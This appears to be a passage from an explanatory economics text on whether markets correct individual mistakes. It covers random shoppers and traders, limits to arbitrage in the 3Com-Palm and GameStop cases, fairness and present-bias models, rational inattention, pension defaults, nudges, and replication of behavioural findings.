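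Friedman argued separately that speculators who buy a currency when it is overvalued and sell it when it is undervalued lose money and eventually have to stop. Those who remain buy low and sell high, which pushes the price towards its proper value. Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarises this argument. But Ljungqvist, in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, built a model in which speculators buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, making exchange rates more volatile. *The Flexible Exchange Rate System* (1987), a review of how floating currencies had worked in practice, reports a lack of stabilising speculation.

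### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that one basic prediction of the theory, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, holds even if nobody maximises anything. Suppose many shoppers each have £12 to spend on tea and coffee, and each divides it at random, with every split equally likely. On average they spend half of their money on tea, so they buy six packets if tea costs £1 and three if it costs £2. They buy less at the higher price because £12 then buys at most six packets instead of twelve.

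The odds need not be even. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that if shoppers spend an average share *a* of their income *I* on tea, average demand is *a* × *I* ÷ price, the same amount a single shopper with a consistent ranking would buy. When *a* is one half, for example, average demand matches that of a shopper whose utility is the number of packets of tea multiplied by the number of packets of coffee. A crowd can therefore look consistent even though many of its members would fail a GARP test.

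The shoppers would buy less tea even if their budgets rose to compensate for the higher price. Suppose coffee costs £1 and tea rises from £1 to £2. If each shopper's budget rises to £18, just enough for the old average basket of six packets of tea and six of coffee, random shoppers buy 4.5 packets of tea on average.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, explain that Becker also considered inert shoppers, who repeat their last purchase if they can. With £18, anyone who used to buy more than six packets of tea cannot afford their old basket. If these shoppers pick a new basket at random and the others keep their old ones, average purchases of tea fall from 6 packets to 3.75.

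Becker meant this as a defence of ordinary economics, but it removes one reason for believing in utility maximisation. In a passage quoted in Murray's *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (2024), he accepted that downward-sloping demand is equally good evidence that households behave as if they were irrational. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use Friedman's own standard to argue against the theory. If random choice predicts market demand equally well and assumes less, economists should not assume rationality, and they lose their grounds for saying that markets give people as much as possible of what they want. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) makes a similar point about welfare. If people buy tea at random, paying £2 for it doesn't show that it was worth £2 to them.

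The same caution applies to average responses in experiments on giving. When Higgs and Uler removed the cap on rebates, the price elasticity of giving was close to −0.9 under both rebates and matches. Students picking points at random on the same budget lines would have produced an elasticity of −1. Evidence that donors maximise utility therefore has to come from tests of individuals' choices.

### Traders who bid at random

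Becker took prices as given, and the economist Israel Kirzner objected that he had not explained where they came from. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random traders set prices in a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make asks, and a trade takes place when the two cross.

Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes one such market with six buyers and six sellers. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and when students traded, prices soon settled in the low eighties. Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with 12 copies of a one-line program. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and what the unit was worth to them. The random traders captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same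 share as the students.

Part of the explanation is that traders can try again. Suppose an item costs the seller nothing and is worth £1 to the buyer, and each names a random price between £0 and £1. The bid exceeds the ask half the time, so a single round captures half the possible gain on average. After five rounds, there is a 97 per cent chance that they have traded.

The rule that the highest bid wins also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose two buyers are bidding for one item. One values it at £100 and the other at less, and each bids a random amount up to their own value.

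| Second buyer's value | Chance that the second buyer wins | Value lost if so | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 5% | £90 | £4.50 |
| £50 | 25% | £50 | £12.50 |
| £90 | 45% | £10 | £4.50 |

Anyone who often wins the item values it almost as much as the person who values it most.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both Gode and Sunder's claim that prices settled and their explanation for the market's efficiency. When they simulated Gode and Sunder's model, prices did not settle. The standard deviation within a trading period was typically 8.5, compared with 1.7 among people. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the auction rules produced the efficiency. Gode and Sunder described the limit on bids as a budget constraint, but no market stops a buyer who has the cash from paying more than an item is worth to her, and no organiser knows that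 value. Without the limit, markets of programs that bid at random were not efficient. The programs were therefore rational in one important way, since they never made a deal that would have left them worse off.

A tea drinker can follow that rule because she knows roughly how much she likes tea. An investor can break it without noticing, because a share's value depends on the company's future payouts. Sunder reports that double auctions for uncertain assets can still reach the price that correct reasoning implies, even when traders use biased rules of thumb. But *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that random traders in a series of connected markets did significantly worse than people usually do, and real investors trade in many connected markets at once.

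### The premises

Market prices can also be accurate because errors cancel out, or because informed traders profit from correcting them. The table lists what each argument requires.

| Argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The billiard player | People practise and quickly see clear results |
| Survival of the best speculators | People who err lose money and leave, and no similar people replace them |
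| Becker's random shoppers | Budgets bind, and people do not spend a larger share of their money on something because its price has risen |
| Gode and Sunder's random traders | Traders know what each unit is worth to them and never accept a loss |
| Errors cancel out | Errors are independent |
| Informed traders correct the price | They have money, time and an affordable way to bet against a price that is too high |

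Becker's premise often fails for shares, because investors tend to put more money into share funds after prices have risen. If tea shoppers behaved like this, they might spend a quarter of their £12 on tea when a packet costs £1 and three quarters when it costs £2. They would then buy three packets at the lower price and 4.5 at the higher one.

The survival argument is also weak for small investors. A professional who loses all her clients' money has to find another job, but an amateur who loses his savings can start trading again with next month's wages. Many losing traders quit, as most of the Brazilian day traders did, but new ones keep arriving.

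### Errors in the same direction

Suppose a share is worth £100 and 10,000 investors each misjudge it by about £20, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, their average estimate will typically be about 20p out. If any two investors' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average will typically be about £6.30 out, and adding another million investors will hardly reduce that error.

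Investors' errors seem to be correlated. Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and Ning Zhu randomly divided a broker's customers into two groups and found that both tended to buy the same shares in the same month. People read the same news, notice the same price rises and talk to one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Why informed traders hold back

An informed trader can profit from an overpriced share by selling it short. She borrows the share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price rises in the meantime, she loses money, and there is no limit to how much she can lose.

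In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann set out a model with two assets that pay identical, certain dividends. One has a fixed price, while the price of the other depends on the mood of "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs. An informed trader who knows that the second asset is too expensive can bet against it, but the noise traders may have pushed its price even higher by the time she needs to close her position. Economists call this danger noise-trader risk, and in the model it keeps prices wrong.

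Suppose enthusiasts have pushed the price of a share worth £100 up to £120, and in a year it is equally likely to trade at £100 or £130. Selling it short for a year makes £20 or loses £10. This is a good bet on average, but a cautious trader will risk only part of her money on it, so the price may stay well above £100.

In the model, irrational speculators can also survive, contrary to Friedman's claim that they must disappear. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset than informed traders are willing to, and can earn a higher average return for bearing a risk that they create themselves. The active households in the brokers' records earned less than the market, so this is probably not how they survived, but the model shows that mistaken beliefs do not always lead to losses.

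Shleifer and Robert Vishny added in 1997 that informed traders are least able to correct a price when it is most wrong, because they usually invest other people's money. Suppose a fund buys shares at £80 each because it correctly judges them to be worth £100. The price then falls to £60, a loss of 25 per cent, and the fund's clients withdraw a third of their money. The manager has to sell a third of the shares, even though the gain she could expect from keeping them has risen from 25 to 67 per cent. Her selling may push the price down further.

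### 3Com and Palm

Economists can rarely prove that a price is wrong, because of the joint hypothesis problem. One exception is when the same asset trades at two prices. Lamont and Thaler (2003) studied the best-known example in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* On 2 March 2000 the networking company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares.

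| At the end of the first day | |
|---|---|
| Price of a Palm share | $95.06 |
| Value of 1.525 Palm shares | $144.97 |
| Price of a 3Com share | $81.81 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com, per share | −$63.16 |

The rest of 3Com was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, yet the share prices of Palm and 3Com implied that it was worth minus $22 billion. Anyone could see this from public information. The next morning, CNNfn's *Palm gains rub off* (2000) reported that the investment bank Lehman Brothers thought 3Com should trade at $170 if Palm stayed near its first-day price. Palm was then at $82.25 and 3Com at $84.31, which still valued the rest of 3Com at minus $41 a share. The anomaly lasted for months.

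In principle, a trader could have bought 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, then borrowed 152.5 shares of Palm and sold them for $14,497. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, she would have used them to return the borrowed ones, keeping $6,316 and the 3Com shares. But so few Palm shares were on the market that borrowing them was very expensive or impossible. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, found lending fees of up to 60 per cent a year. At that rate, borrowing $14,497 worth of Palm until December, when 3Com intended to finish the handover, would have cost about $6,500, more than the $6,316. At the 25 per cent that lenders charged in April, it would have cost about $2,700.

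The handover might also have fallen through, since 3Com could cancel it and wanted a favourable tax ruling first. Cherkes and colleagues cite a study of 84 cases in which a parent company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30 per cent of them, the prices never converged.

Cherkes and colleagues conclude that the market priced the shares correctly. The owner of a Palm share could lend it out for a fee, but 3Com could not lend the Palm shares it held, so a Palm share was worth more held directly than through 3Com. They calculate that if lenders charged 34 per cent a year and 3Com was a year away from distributing its Palm shares to its shareholders, lending fees would account for $28 of the price of a $100 Palm share.

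Lamont and Thaler agree that nobody could easily profit, but add that high shorting costs explain only why informed traders did not push Palm's price down, not why anyone paid so much for it. Not every owner can collect the fee for lending shares, because a short seller sells the borrowed share to someone else, and somebody has to hold it without lending it. Cherkes and colleagues admit that this puzzle remains, and suggest that such owners doubted that 3Com would hand over its Palm shares. That seems a weak reason to prefer Palm shares to 3Com shares, since 3Com would otherwise still have owned 95 per cent of Palm.

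Pricing errors this obvious are rare. Lamont and Thaler found 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, and only six of the parent companies clearly had a negative implied value. But the obstacles that stopped traders from correcting Palm's price can also preserve errors that nobody can prove.

### GameStop

In January 2021 thousands of small investors, many of whom discussed their trades on Reddit, bought shares in GameStop, a struggling American chain of video-game shops. Professional investors had bet heavily against the company by selling short more shares than were available for public trading. The price closed at $148 on 26 January, $348 the next day and $90 on 2 February.

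A trader who sold GameStop short at $148 could have made $58 a share a week later. But after one day she was losing $200 a share, and her broker would have demanded cash to cover the loss. The hedge fund Melvin Capital, which had bet against GameStop for years, lost more than half its value that month and announced in 2022 that it was closing. The case combines three things that keep prices wrong: errors in the same direction, noise-trader risk, and impatient lenders and clients.

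Short sellers who bought shares to limit their losses added to GameStop's rise, but staff at the American market regulator found that their purchases were a small part of total buying. We also cannot be sure what the company was worth. Investors who liked it at $20 were arguably right that professionals had undervalued it, but hardly anyone could justify $348 from its prospects.

Something similar happened in May 2024, when the best-known of the 2021 buyers, Keith Gill, returned to social media. GameStop's price rose from about $17 to $49 in two trading days and fell back to $22 by the end of the week. The company sold 45 million new shares that month for about $933 million. Selling new shares is another way to bring down a price that is too high, and a company can do it without borrowing shares. But the buyers also put almost a billion dollars into a shrinking chain of shops, so a mistaken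 price can affect where money goes in the rest of the economy.

### Prices that are hard to beat

If prices were often wrong in ways that were easy to exploit, professional investors should do better than the market, but most do worse. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compares funds with its own share indices, reported that about 65 per cent of funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2024, and about 90 per cent did worse over 15 years.

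This is good evidence that an ordinary saver should not expect to find bargains, but weaker evidence that prices are right. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's. The average investor who pays a fund manager will therefore fall behind the market, however wrong prices are. Lamont and Thaler separate the claim that nobody can easily beat the market from the claim that prices reflect true value. Palm fits only the first claim, because its price was wrong but almost nobody could make money from the error.

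### Learning by trading

Markets may also teach people to make fewer mistakes. In an experiment published in 2003, List gave each participant at a sports card show one of two souvenirs at random and offered to exchange it for the other. Because chance had decided who got which, about half of the participants should have wanted to swap. About 23 per cent of ordinary visitors did so, compared with about 45 per cent of dealers, so only the visitors showed a strong reluctance to part with what they had. Further tests suggested that trading experience reduced this reluctance, rather than trading attracting people who never had it.

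Card dealers are much like the billiard player because they often trade familiar objects and soon see whether they have done well. Finance professionals learn less reliably. In 2005 Michael Haigh and List found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade showed more myopic loss aversion than students did. The fund managers who bought well and sold badly also had plenty of practice, but they got little feedback on what they had sold.

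### Who corrects a donor?

Tom loses money when he keeps the wrong share, and he can see the loss. If Ruth gives to a charity that treats few patients, the loss falls on the people who go untreated, and she never meets them. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that charity differs from ordinary trade in this way, because donors pay for something that someone else receives, and donors cannot easily check whether it arrived. He thought this was one reason donors prefer organisations that are barred from paying out profits, since their managers have less to gain by cheating. That rule protects donors from fraud but not from supporting an honest charity that achieves little.

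Ruth may also have a reason not to find out. Paul Niehaus's *A Theory of Good Intentions* (2014) models donors who enjoy believing they have helped. People who buy a bad kettle discover their mistake when they use it, but donors who never see the result can go on believing they helped. The people in the laboratory who chose not to learn the other player's payoff protected themselves in a similar way.

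Competition between charities does not correct donors' mistakes, because charities survive by attracting donors. If donors like low overheads and ignore evidence about results, charities with low overheads will grow. Organisations such as GiveWell, which recommends charities that do a great deal of good for each dollar, help donors who look for advice but do not penalise those who ignore it.

Informed donors can partly correct other donors' mistakes, somewhat as informed traders correct prices. If many people give to a famous charity that no longer needs the money, a pure altruist will move her own gifts to a neglected one. She pays for this correction herself, whereas a trader who corrects a price expects to make a profit. Because nobody can sell a charity short, she can do no more once she gives nothing to the famous one.

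## How economists changed their models and policies

Markets don't correct many of the mistakes that investors and donors make, so economists who wanted better predictions had to change their model of the individual. The table sorts these changes by how far each departs from the usual assumption that people maximise utility.

| Change | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Widening what people value | Consistent choice, expected utility, accurate beliefs | Self-interest |
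| Rewriting the formula for risk or belief | A formula that the person maximises | Expected utility or accurate beliefs |
| Limiting attention and computation | People pursue their own goals | The ability to compare every option |
| Rejecting the standard | People want decisions that turn out well | Maximisation as the test of a good decision |

### Fairness

Economists give up least when they keep a person who maximises a utility function and simply add other people's payoffs to it. Warm glow is a similar addition. The most influential model of this kind assumes that people dislike unequal payoffs. For two people, the formula that Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* is

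*U* = *x* − *b* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *a* · max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *x* is the person's own payoff and *y* is the other's. The number *b* measures how much she minds being behind, and *a* how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *a* is no larger than *b*. They also keep *a* below 1, because someone with a higher value would throw money away just to reduce her lead.

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers a responder £2 out of £10, and the responder's *b*, the weight she puts on getting less than the other player, is 0.5. The proposer would get £6 more than her, so accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6, or −1. Refusing gives her 0 because both players then get nothing. She refuses, and would refuse any offer below £2.50.

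The same woman can look selfish in a market. Suppose the proposer offers the same £1 to two responders, and chance decides who gets it if both accept. With more than two players, the formula averages the penalties over the other players. If she refuses and the other responder accepts, she has nothing while the others have £9 and £1, and her utility is −2.50. If she accepts and gets the pound, her utility is about −1.13 (with *a* at 0.25). She therefore accepts, because refusing can no longer prevent the inequality. Fehr and Charness (2024) report in *Social Preferences* that proposers in such experiments offer much less, and responders refuse far less often, than when there is only one responder. So when a competitive market behaves as self-interest predicts, that is poor evidence that the people in it are selfish.

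The formula does worse with dictator games. It implies that a dictator keeps everything if *a* is below one half and splits the money equally if *a* is above it, whereas many real dictators give something in between. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for *b* and 0.33 for *a*. Someone with these values would refuse offers below about £2.40 in the ultimatum game and give nothing as a dictator. About 40 per cent of the estimates of *b* were zero or negative, which means those people did not mind being behind. Estimates of *b* were higher in games where the players' decisions affected one another than in tasks where one person decided alone. This suggests that people react to how others treat them as well as to the final payoffs, and some later models include such reactions. Fehr and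 Charness conclude that a large majority of people care about others' payoffs in some way.

### Small extensions to the formula

Prospect theory replaces expected utility with another formula for predicting choices. Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, recommends building such theories as "portable extensions" of existing ones. An extension should reduce to the old theory at certain parameter values and make predictions wherever the old theory does. Researchers can then estimate the parameters and see whether the data support the old theory's values.

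Present bias is one example of a change to the standard model. Someone with present bias values every later cost or benefit at a fraction of a present one, say 0.7. Suppose joining a pension takes effort that a worker values at £10 and brings her a later benefit worth £12. Joining today is worth 0.7 × 12 − 10, or −£1.60. Joining next week is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10), or £1.40, because the effort is then also in the future. So every week she plans to join the following week. If the fraction is 1, this is the standard model and she joins at once.

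The same method works for beliefs. Tom sees a share trading at £100 and, from his own information alone, would value it at £110. If the correct weights are a tenth on his information and the rest on the market price, the accurate estimate is £101, and the £1 gain wouldn't cover trading costs of 2 per cent. If he gives his information three times the correct weight, he estimates £103 and buys. His multiplier is then 3, whereas accurate beliefs would have a multiplier of 1.

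An extension is portable only if its parameter is similar across settings. The parameter for loss aversion varies in some experiments, and Walasek and Stewart made loss aversion disappear by changing the range of gambles. It is therefore risky to predict behaviour in one task using a parameter estimated in another, even when the same formula applies to both.

### Limited attention

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people cannot compare every option, so they look until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Suppose a woman is selling her car. Each day she gets an offer that is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and each day of waiting costs her £20. The best policy is to take the first offer of £800 or more, because if she already has an offer of £800, waiting another day would bring an average gain of £20, the same as the cost. If she holds out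 for £800 only because her brother got that much, she behaves just like a maximiser. But if the cost of waiting rose to £45 a day, a maximiser would accept £700, whereas a satisficer might go on asking for £800 until she got tired of waiting.

In 2011 Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin reported an experiment in which most participants examined options one at a time and stopped at one that was good enough. Simon answered Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions by arguing that nobody can use the law of falling bodies in a vacuum to predict how a heavy object sinks in molasses (quoted in Altman, 2021, *Methodological challenges in Behavioural Economics*).

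Other economists still assumed that people maximise utility, but added the effort of thinking to their models. In rational inattention, which Christopher Sims proposed in 2003, people decide how much to find out, and getting information takes effort. Suppose a saver has to pick one of two funds. One will pay her £10 more than the other, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Finding out for certain which fund is better takes about 0.69 units of information, and the effort of getting each unit is as bad for her as losing £5.

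| Plan | Chance of picking the better fund | Average gain | Cost of attention | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | £5.00 | £0 | £5.00 |
| Look for a while | 88% | £8.81 | £1.64 | £7.17 |
| Find out for certain | 100% | £10.00 | £3.47 | £6.53 |

She does best to spend some time comparing the funds. If *d* is the difference between the funds and *c* the cost of a unit of information, she should aim to pick the better fund with probability e^(*d*/*c*)/(1 + e^(*d*/*c*)). With only £1 at stake, she would pick it just 55 per cent of the time. Although her choices look careless, they follow a rule that researchers can test by checking whether mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

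One objection to models in which people choose the best amount of attention to give a problem is that working out this amount can be harder than solving the problem. Another is that some fund managers research what they buy but neglect what they sell, even though the neglect costs their funds far more than thinking about sales would.

Economists disagree about whether to keep maximisation in models of limited rationality. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, models the steps in people's reasoning, such as when a cheat starts from the truth and alters it. Rabin (2013), in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics*, defends maximising models as a way to make small, imperfect improvements without losing precision. Gabaix (2011), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, uses a maximising model to test which textbook results hold when people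 pay only partial attention. One that fails is the result that people buy the same things if all prices and incomes double. A shopper who notices her pay rise but only part of the rise in prices will think she is richer.

### When a simple rule is right

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects expected utility as the standard for rational choice. Kahneman and Tversky's followers usually treat departures from it as errors, but Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can beat a careful calculation when the calculation relies on numbers that nobody knows accurately. *What is behavioural economics* (2026) describes a wider school that shares this view and thinks people are generally rational and use strategies that suit their circumstances.

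The best-known test concerns the method for choosing investments that won Harry Markowitz a Nobel prize. The method calculates the best trade-off between risk and return from each asset's average return and volatility, and from how the assets move together. To use it for 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 350 numbers. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 versions of the method with the rule of putting the same amount into every asset. They used past data to choose each portfolio and later data to judge it. Across seven sets of data, none of the 14 was consistently better than dividing the money equally.

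The method fails because it puts a lot of money into assets that did well in the sample by chance, and their luck doesn't last. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that an investor choosing among 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before the method beat dividing the money equally. Gigerenzer often points out that Markowitz divided his own pension contributions equally between shares and bonds.

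Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the samples used to estimate average returns were too short. When they used longer periods, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the original study's design had caused unusually heavy trading. They found that optimised portfolios often did better than equal division, although trading costs could wipe out the gain.

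The result of equal division also depends on which funds are available. In 2001 Benartzi and Thaler found that some workers divide their pension contributions evenly among whatever funds their employer offers. With one share fund and one bond fund, such a worker puts half of her money into shares. If the employer adds two more share funds, she puts three quarters into shares, although neither her age nor her attitude to risk has changed. DeMiguel and colleagues tested the rule on ready-made portfolios of many shares, so their result gives little support to Tom's two-company portfolio. Gigerenzer's general point still holds, because even the critics' methods beat equal division by estimating fewer uncertain numbers or by estimating them more cautiously. But he needs to specify where each rule works, just as Friedman did.

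### Automatic pension saving

Employers and governments have used this research to change how people save. Under automatic enrolment, a worker joins the pension scheme unless she opts out. This greatly increases membership at first, although the standard theory implies that it should hardly matter, since filling in a form takes minutes and a pension lasts for decades. The gap then narrows as workers who were not automatically enrolled join on their own. In a chart from the NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25 per cent of the workers who started before automatic enrolment had joined after one month, and about 80 per cent after 20 months.

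Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured the long-run effect of automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions at nine American firms. Each firm introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011, but only for new staff. The researchers compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Using a calculation like those in the early studies, they estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income. Their full calculation gave 0.6 per cent. For someone earning $50,000 a year, this lowers the estimated increase in yearly saving from $1,300 to $300.

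Choi and colleagues give four reasons:

- Workers outside the automatic schemes raised their own contributions over time.
- Only 43 per cent of workers accepted the first automatic increase, in a larger group of 21 firms, whereas an earlier study had reported that about 85 per cent accept such increases.
- Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- People who left withdrew 42 per cent of the money in their accounts.

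The estimate comes from only nine firms and assumes that people who change jobs behave the same way at the next firm. When the researchers assumed that more workers accepted the increases, as they do in plans run by the fund company Vanguard, the combined effect of the two policies rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income. The result may also be specific to the United States, where people can easily withdraw their savings when they leave a job. In Britain, workers did not opt out significantly more often when the minimum contribution rose from 2 to 8 per cent of pay, though opting out meant losing a larger employer contribution.

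The catching-up suggests that many workers already had a savings goal and were slow to act on it. Taha Choukhmane showed that a model of forward-looking savers who maximise utility can reproduce much of this pattern if they find changing a contribution about as bad as losing $250. The strong initial effect of a default is therefore weaker evidence against utility maximisation than it first seems.

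### Nudges at scale

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and barely alters what the options cost. Charities use defaults too. In an experiment published in 2019, Steffen Altmann and colleagues varied the amount already filled in on a German donation website's form. Many donors accepted the suggested amount, but the charities' total income did not change, because some people gave more than they otherwise would have and others gave less.

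Governments have set up more than 200 teams to design nudges. Most of these nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, are cheaper and weaker than defaults. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared every trial by two of the largest American teams with trials in academic journals, leaving out changes to defaults.

| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
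| People | about 505,000 | 23 million |
| Typical number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in the share who did what the nudge encouraged | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A typical academic trial needed an increase of about 4.4 points for a statistically significant result. If a nudge's true effect on take-up was 1.4 points, a trial would reach that threshold only if chance roughly tripled the measured effect, and journals mostly published the trials that reached it. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges, since academics more often met people face to face. An increase of 1.4 points can still be worth having, because a reworded letter costs almost nothing.

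Even the measured effect of a nudge may come partly from people doing what they would have done anyway at another time or place. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) re-examined a trial of text reminders to get a Covid vaccination. Within four weeks, the reminders raised vaccinations at the hospital system that sent them by 2.8 percentage points, but raised vaccinations across California by only 1.0 point. After eight weeks, the statewide increase was 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. Across 123 trials of many kinds, they also found that nudges had smaller effects when few people were already inclined to act. Both results suggest that nudges mostly help people do what they already wanted to do, and seldom change what they want.

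### Who is better off?

Economists usually infer that a policy makes people better off if it gives them something they would choose. That inference fails when people's choices depend on the form they fill in. For example, a worker might choose to contribute a different share of her pay on different forms, even though every form offers the same options of 0, 3, 6 or 10 per cent.

| Amount already filled in | What she chooses |
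|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% |

In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge an employee's welfare without deciding which of her choices reveals her true preference. Under this method, one option is better for her than another if she never picks the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. She never picks a contribution of 10 per cent, so 0, 3 and 6 per cent are all better for her than that. But she has picked each of those three when the other two were available, so the method can't rank them. An employer who accepts this reasoning can rule out 10 per cent but can't say which of the other three is best.

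Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the range by discarding choices made by mistake, as long as the evidence of a mistake comes from something other than the choice itself. If the employer learned that the worker never opened the letter when the form said 0, it could ignore that choice, and both 3 and 6 would then beat 0. Similarly, a charity could ignore the choices of the Japanese donors who misunderstood the rebate they were offered. Such evidence is hard to find when someone understands the options and still procrastinates.

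Altman objects that nudging replaces people's own judgement with that of experts, and would rather improve the information and conditions in which people choose. This objection is stronger against some nudges than others. Anyone can leave an automatic pension, but someone has to choose the default, and no default is neutral. The pension withdrawals raise the same problem. A woman who loses her job and takes out her savings to pay the rent may be choosing well, while a colleague who spends his on a holiday may regret it. Choi and colleagues suggest making old pension savings harder to reach, which would protect him but make it harder for her to pay the rent.

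### Testing the evidence again

Economists have also begun to check how reliable their findings are. In April 2026 Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which re-tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. They chose the papers at random from those published between 2009 and 2018, but could repeat only the studies that were feasible to repeat. Most of the new studies were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size.

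The replications found a statistically significant result matching the original pattern for 55 per cent of the claims and 49 per cent of the papers. Across thirteen ways of judging success, the rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent, with a median of 49. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome instead of 6. Economics had the lowest rate, with about 10 of 24 papers replicating, but the differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

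A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, since the people or the circumstances may have differed. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same results and found that one original study and one replication often don't provide enough evidence to tell whether the claim is true. Combining the two, with a correction for bias in the original, gave estimated effects much closer to the replication's than to the original's.

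Checking a study's calculations is easier than repeating the study. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. That count includes discrepancies in appendices, so it does not show how many conclusions would change.

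It is sensible to expect a behavioural effect to be less than half as large as a single published study reports, and to give much more weight to effects that several teams have found. By that standard, there is good evidence that people gamble more when a choice is described as a loss, since researchers found this in all 19 countries where they looked for it, but the identifiable victim effect is not well supported. The same adjustment applies to single studies that favour the standard theory, because Tyner and colleagues drew on economics as a whole, not only behavioural economics. Governments should also plan larger trials, because a team that expects a nudge to raise take-up by 1.4 percentage points instead of 8.7 needs nearly 40 times as many people to detect the effect.
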